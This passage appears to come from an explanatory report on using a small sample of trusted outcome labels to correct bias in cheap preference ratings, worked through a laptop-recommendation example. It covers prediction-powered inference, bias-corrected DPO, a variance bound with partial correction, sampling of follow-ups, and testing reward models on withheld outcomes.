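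Immediate ratings are still better in some cases. If their bias were below about 1.4 points, the 10,000 ratings would give a more accurate estimate than the outcomes. Ratings can also be better when the developer needs more detailed estimates. If she wanted a separate estimate for each of 100 kinds of buyer, she would have only 30 outcomes per kind, and the typical error would be about 15 points. With 100 ratings per kind, the typical error would be about 11 points, including both chance and the 10-point bias.

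### Correcting the ratings with a sample of outcomes

The developer can keep all 10,000 ratings and use the outcomes to measure their bias. Suppose that among the 3,000 requests with outcomes, annotators chose the thin laptop 56% of the time, but it was the better recommendation only 46% of the time, after allowing for luck. The ratings are about 10 points too favourable to the thin laptop. Subtracting 10 points from the 55% in the full set gives a corrected figure of 45%.

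Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) cites a growing body of work that uses it to evaluate AI systems by combining cheap model judgements with a smaller amount of human feedback.

The same idea works in training. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, adapt DPO to use many labels from a model and a few trusted ones. Their corrected loss is

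average loss with cheap labels − average of (loss with cheap label − loss with trusted label)

where the left-hand average covers the cheaply labelled pairs and the other covers only the pairs with both labels. If the two labels for a pair agree, the difference is zero. If they disagree, the subtraction counteracts the pull of the cheap label and adds a pull towards the trusted one. When a different model wrote the trusted pairs, Xia and colleagues give more weight to those that the current model would have been likely to write.

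They tested this by training a small model to write positive film reviews. They flipped 40% of the labels at random, then restored the correct labels for 20% of the pairs. The trained model's reviews were more positive than the original model's in 83.9% of cases without the correction and 93.3% with it. When all the labels were correct, the figure was 96.1%.

That is a substantial gain, but random flips are easier to handle than the bias in the laptop example. They weaken every preference in the same proportion without favouring one kind of answer, so extra data can largely make up for them. The "correct" labels for the reviews also came from another language model, not from observed outcomes. *DeDPO* (2026), a related method for image generators, reportedly matches or beats training on fully human-labelled data, but its standard is human judgement, which isn't outcome evidence either.

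Cheap labels add less to an outcome sample than their number suggests. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that if a correction removes all the bias, the size of the trusted sample sets a minimum level of chance error, which more cheap labels can't reduce. For a simple percentage, the smallest possible variance is

V × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N]

where V is the variance of a single outcome label, n the number of outcomes, N the total number of cheap labels, and ρ the correlation between the two kinds of label. If annotators identify the better laptop 80% of the time, the correlation in the example is about 0.37, because luck affects the outcomes too. All 10,000 ratings then make the 3,000 outcomes about as informative as 3,300. Even perfect annotators would raise the figure only to about 4,000.

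Frankel and colleagues therefore propose accepting some bias in return for less chance error. The developer applies only a fraction a of the correction, and the best fraction is approximately

a = B² / (B² + F)

where B is the bias of the cheap labels and F is the minimum variance when there are unlimited cheap labels. In the laptop example, F is about 2 squared percentage points. With a 10-point bias, she should apply 98% of the correction, but with a one-point bias only 33%. If she divides the buyers into 100 kinds, F becomes 100 times larger for each kind, and she should apply only about a third of the correction even with a 10-point bias.

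She doesn't know the true bias, so she has to estimate it. Frankel and colleagues use the trusted examples to adjust the correction during training. They report better results than earlier methods in tests that included training a three-billion-parameter Llama model on chat preferences and school maths problems. The maths test comes closest to outcome evidence, because the problems have known answers. The algebra doesn't depend on where the trusted labels come from, so a developer could use buyers' outcomes in the same way, but these experiments don't show how well that would work.

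The correction is reliable only if the sample resembles the rest of the data. Most of the earlier work cited in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* assumes that researchers choose what to label without regard to previous results. The 3,000 buyers who reply may not resemble the rest. The developer might learn more by choosing 500 buyers at random and paying nearly all of them to answer than by accepting 3,000 volunteers.

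Coherence checks can help a developer decide which buyers to follow up. An outcome is more likely to change the result when annotators contradict themselves or one another about a buyer's request. The developer could follow up half of the buyers who made those requests and a tenth of the rest, as long as she counts each outcome from the second group five times as heavily. But she can't skip the requests on which everyone agrees, because the annotators may all be making the same mistake.

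The laptop developer should also keep some outcomes out of training to test the finished reward model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) similarly tests reward models separately against 16,038 preferences from a large crowd and against automatic checks of whether answers are correct. A reward model that got better at predicting the crowd's preferences but not at picking correct answers might only have learned what sounds convincing. With 500 withheld outcomes and the same amount of luck, the developer could measure how often her reward model picks the better laptop to within about seven percentage points. To find out whether the assistant's advice had improved, she would still have to randomly assign new buyers to the old or new version and see which laptops they kept.
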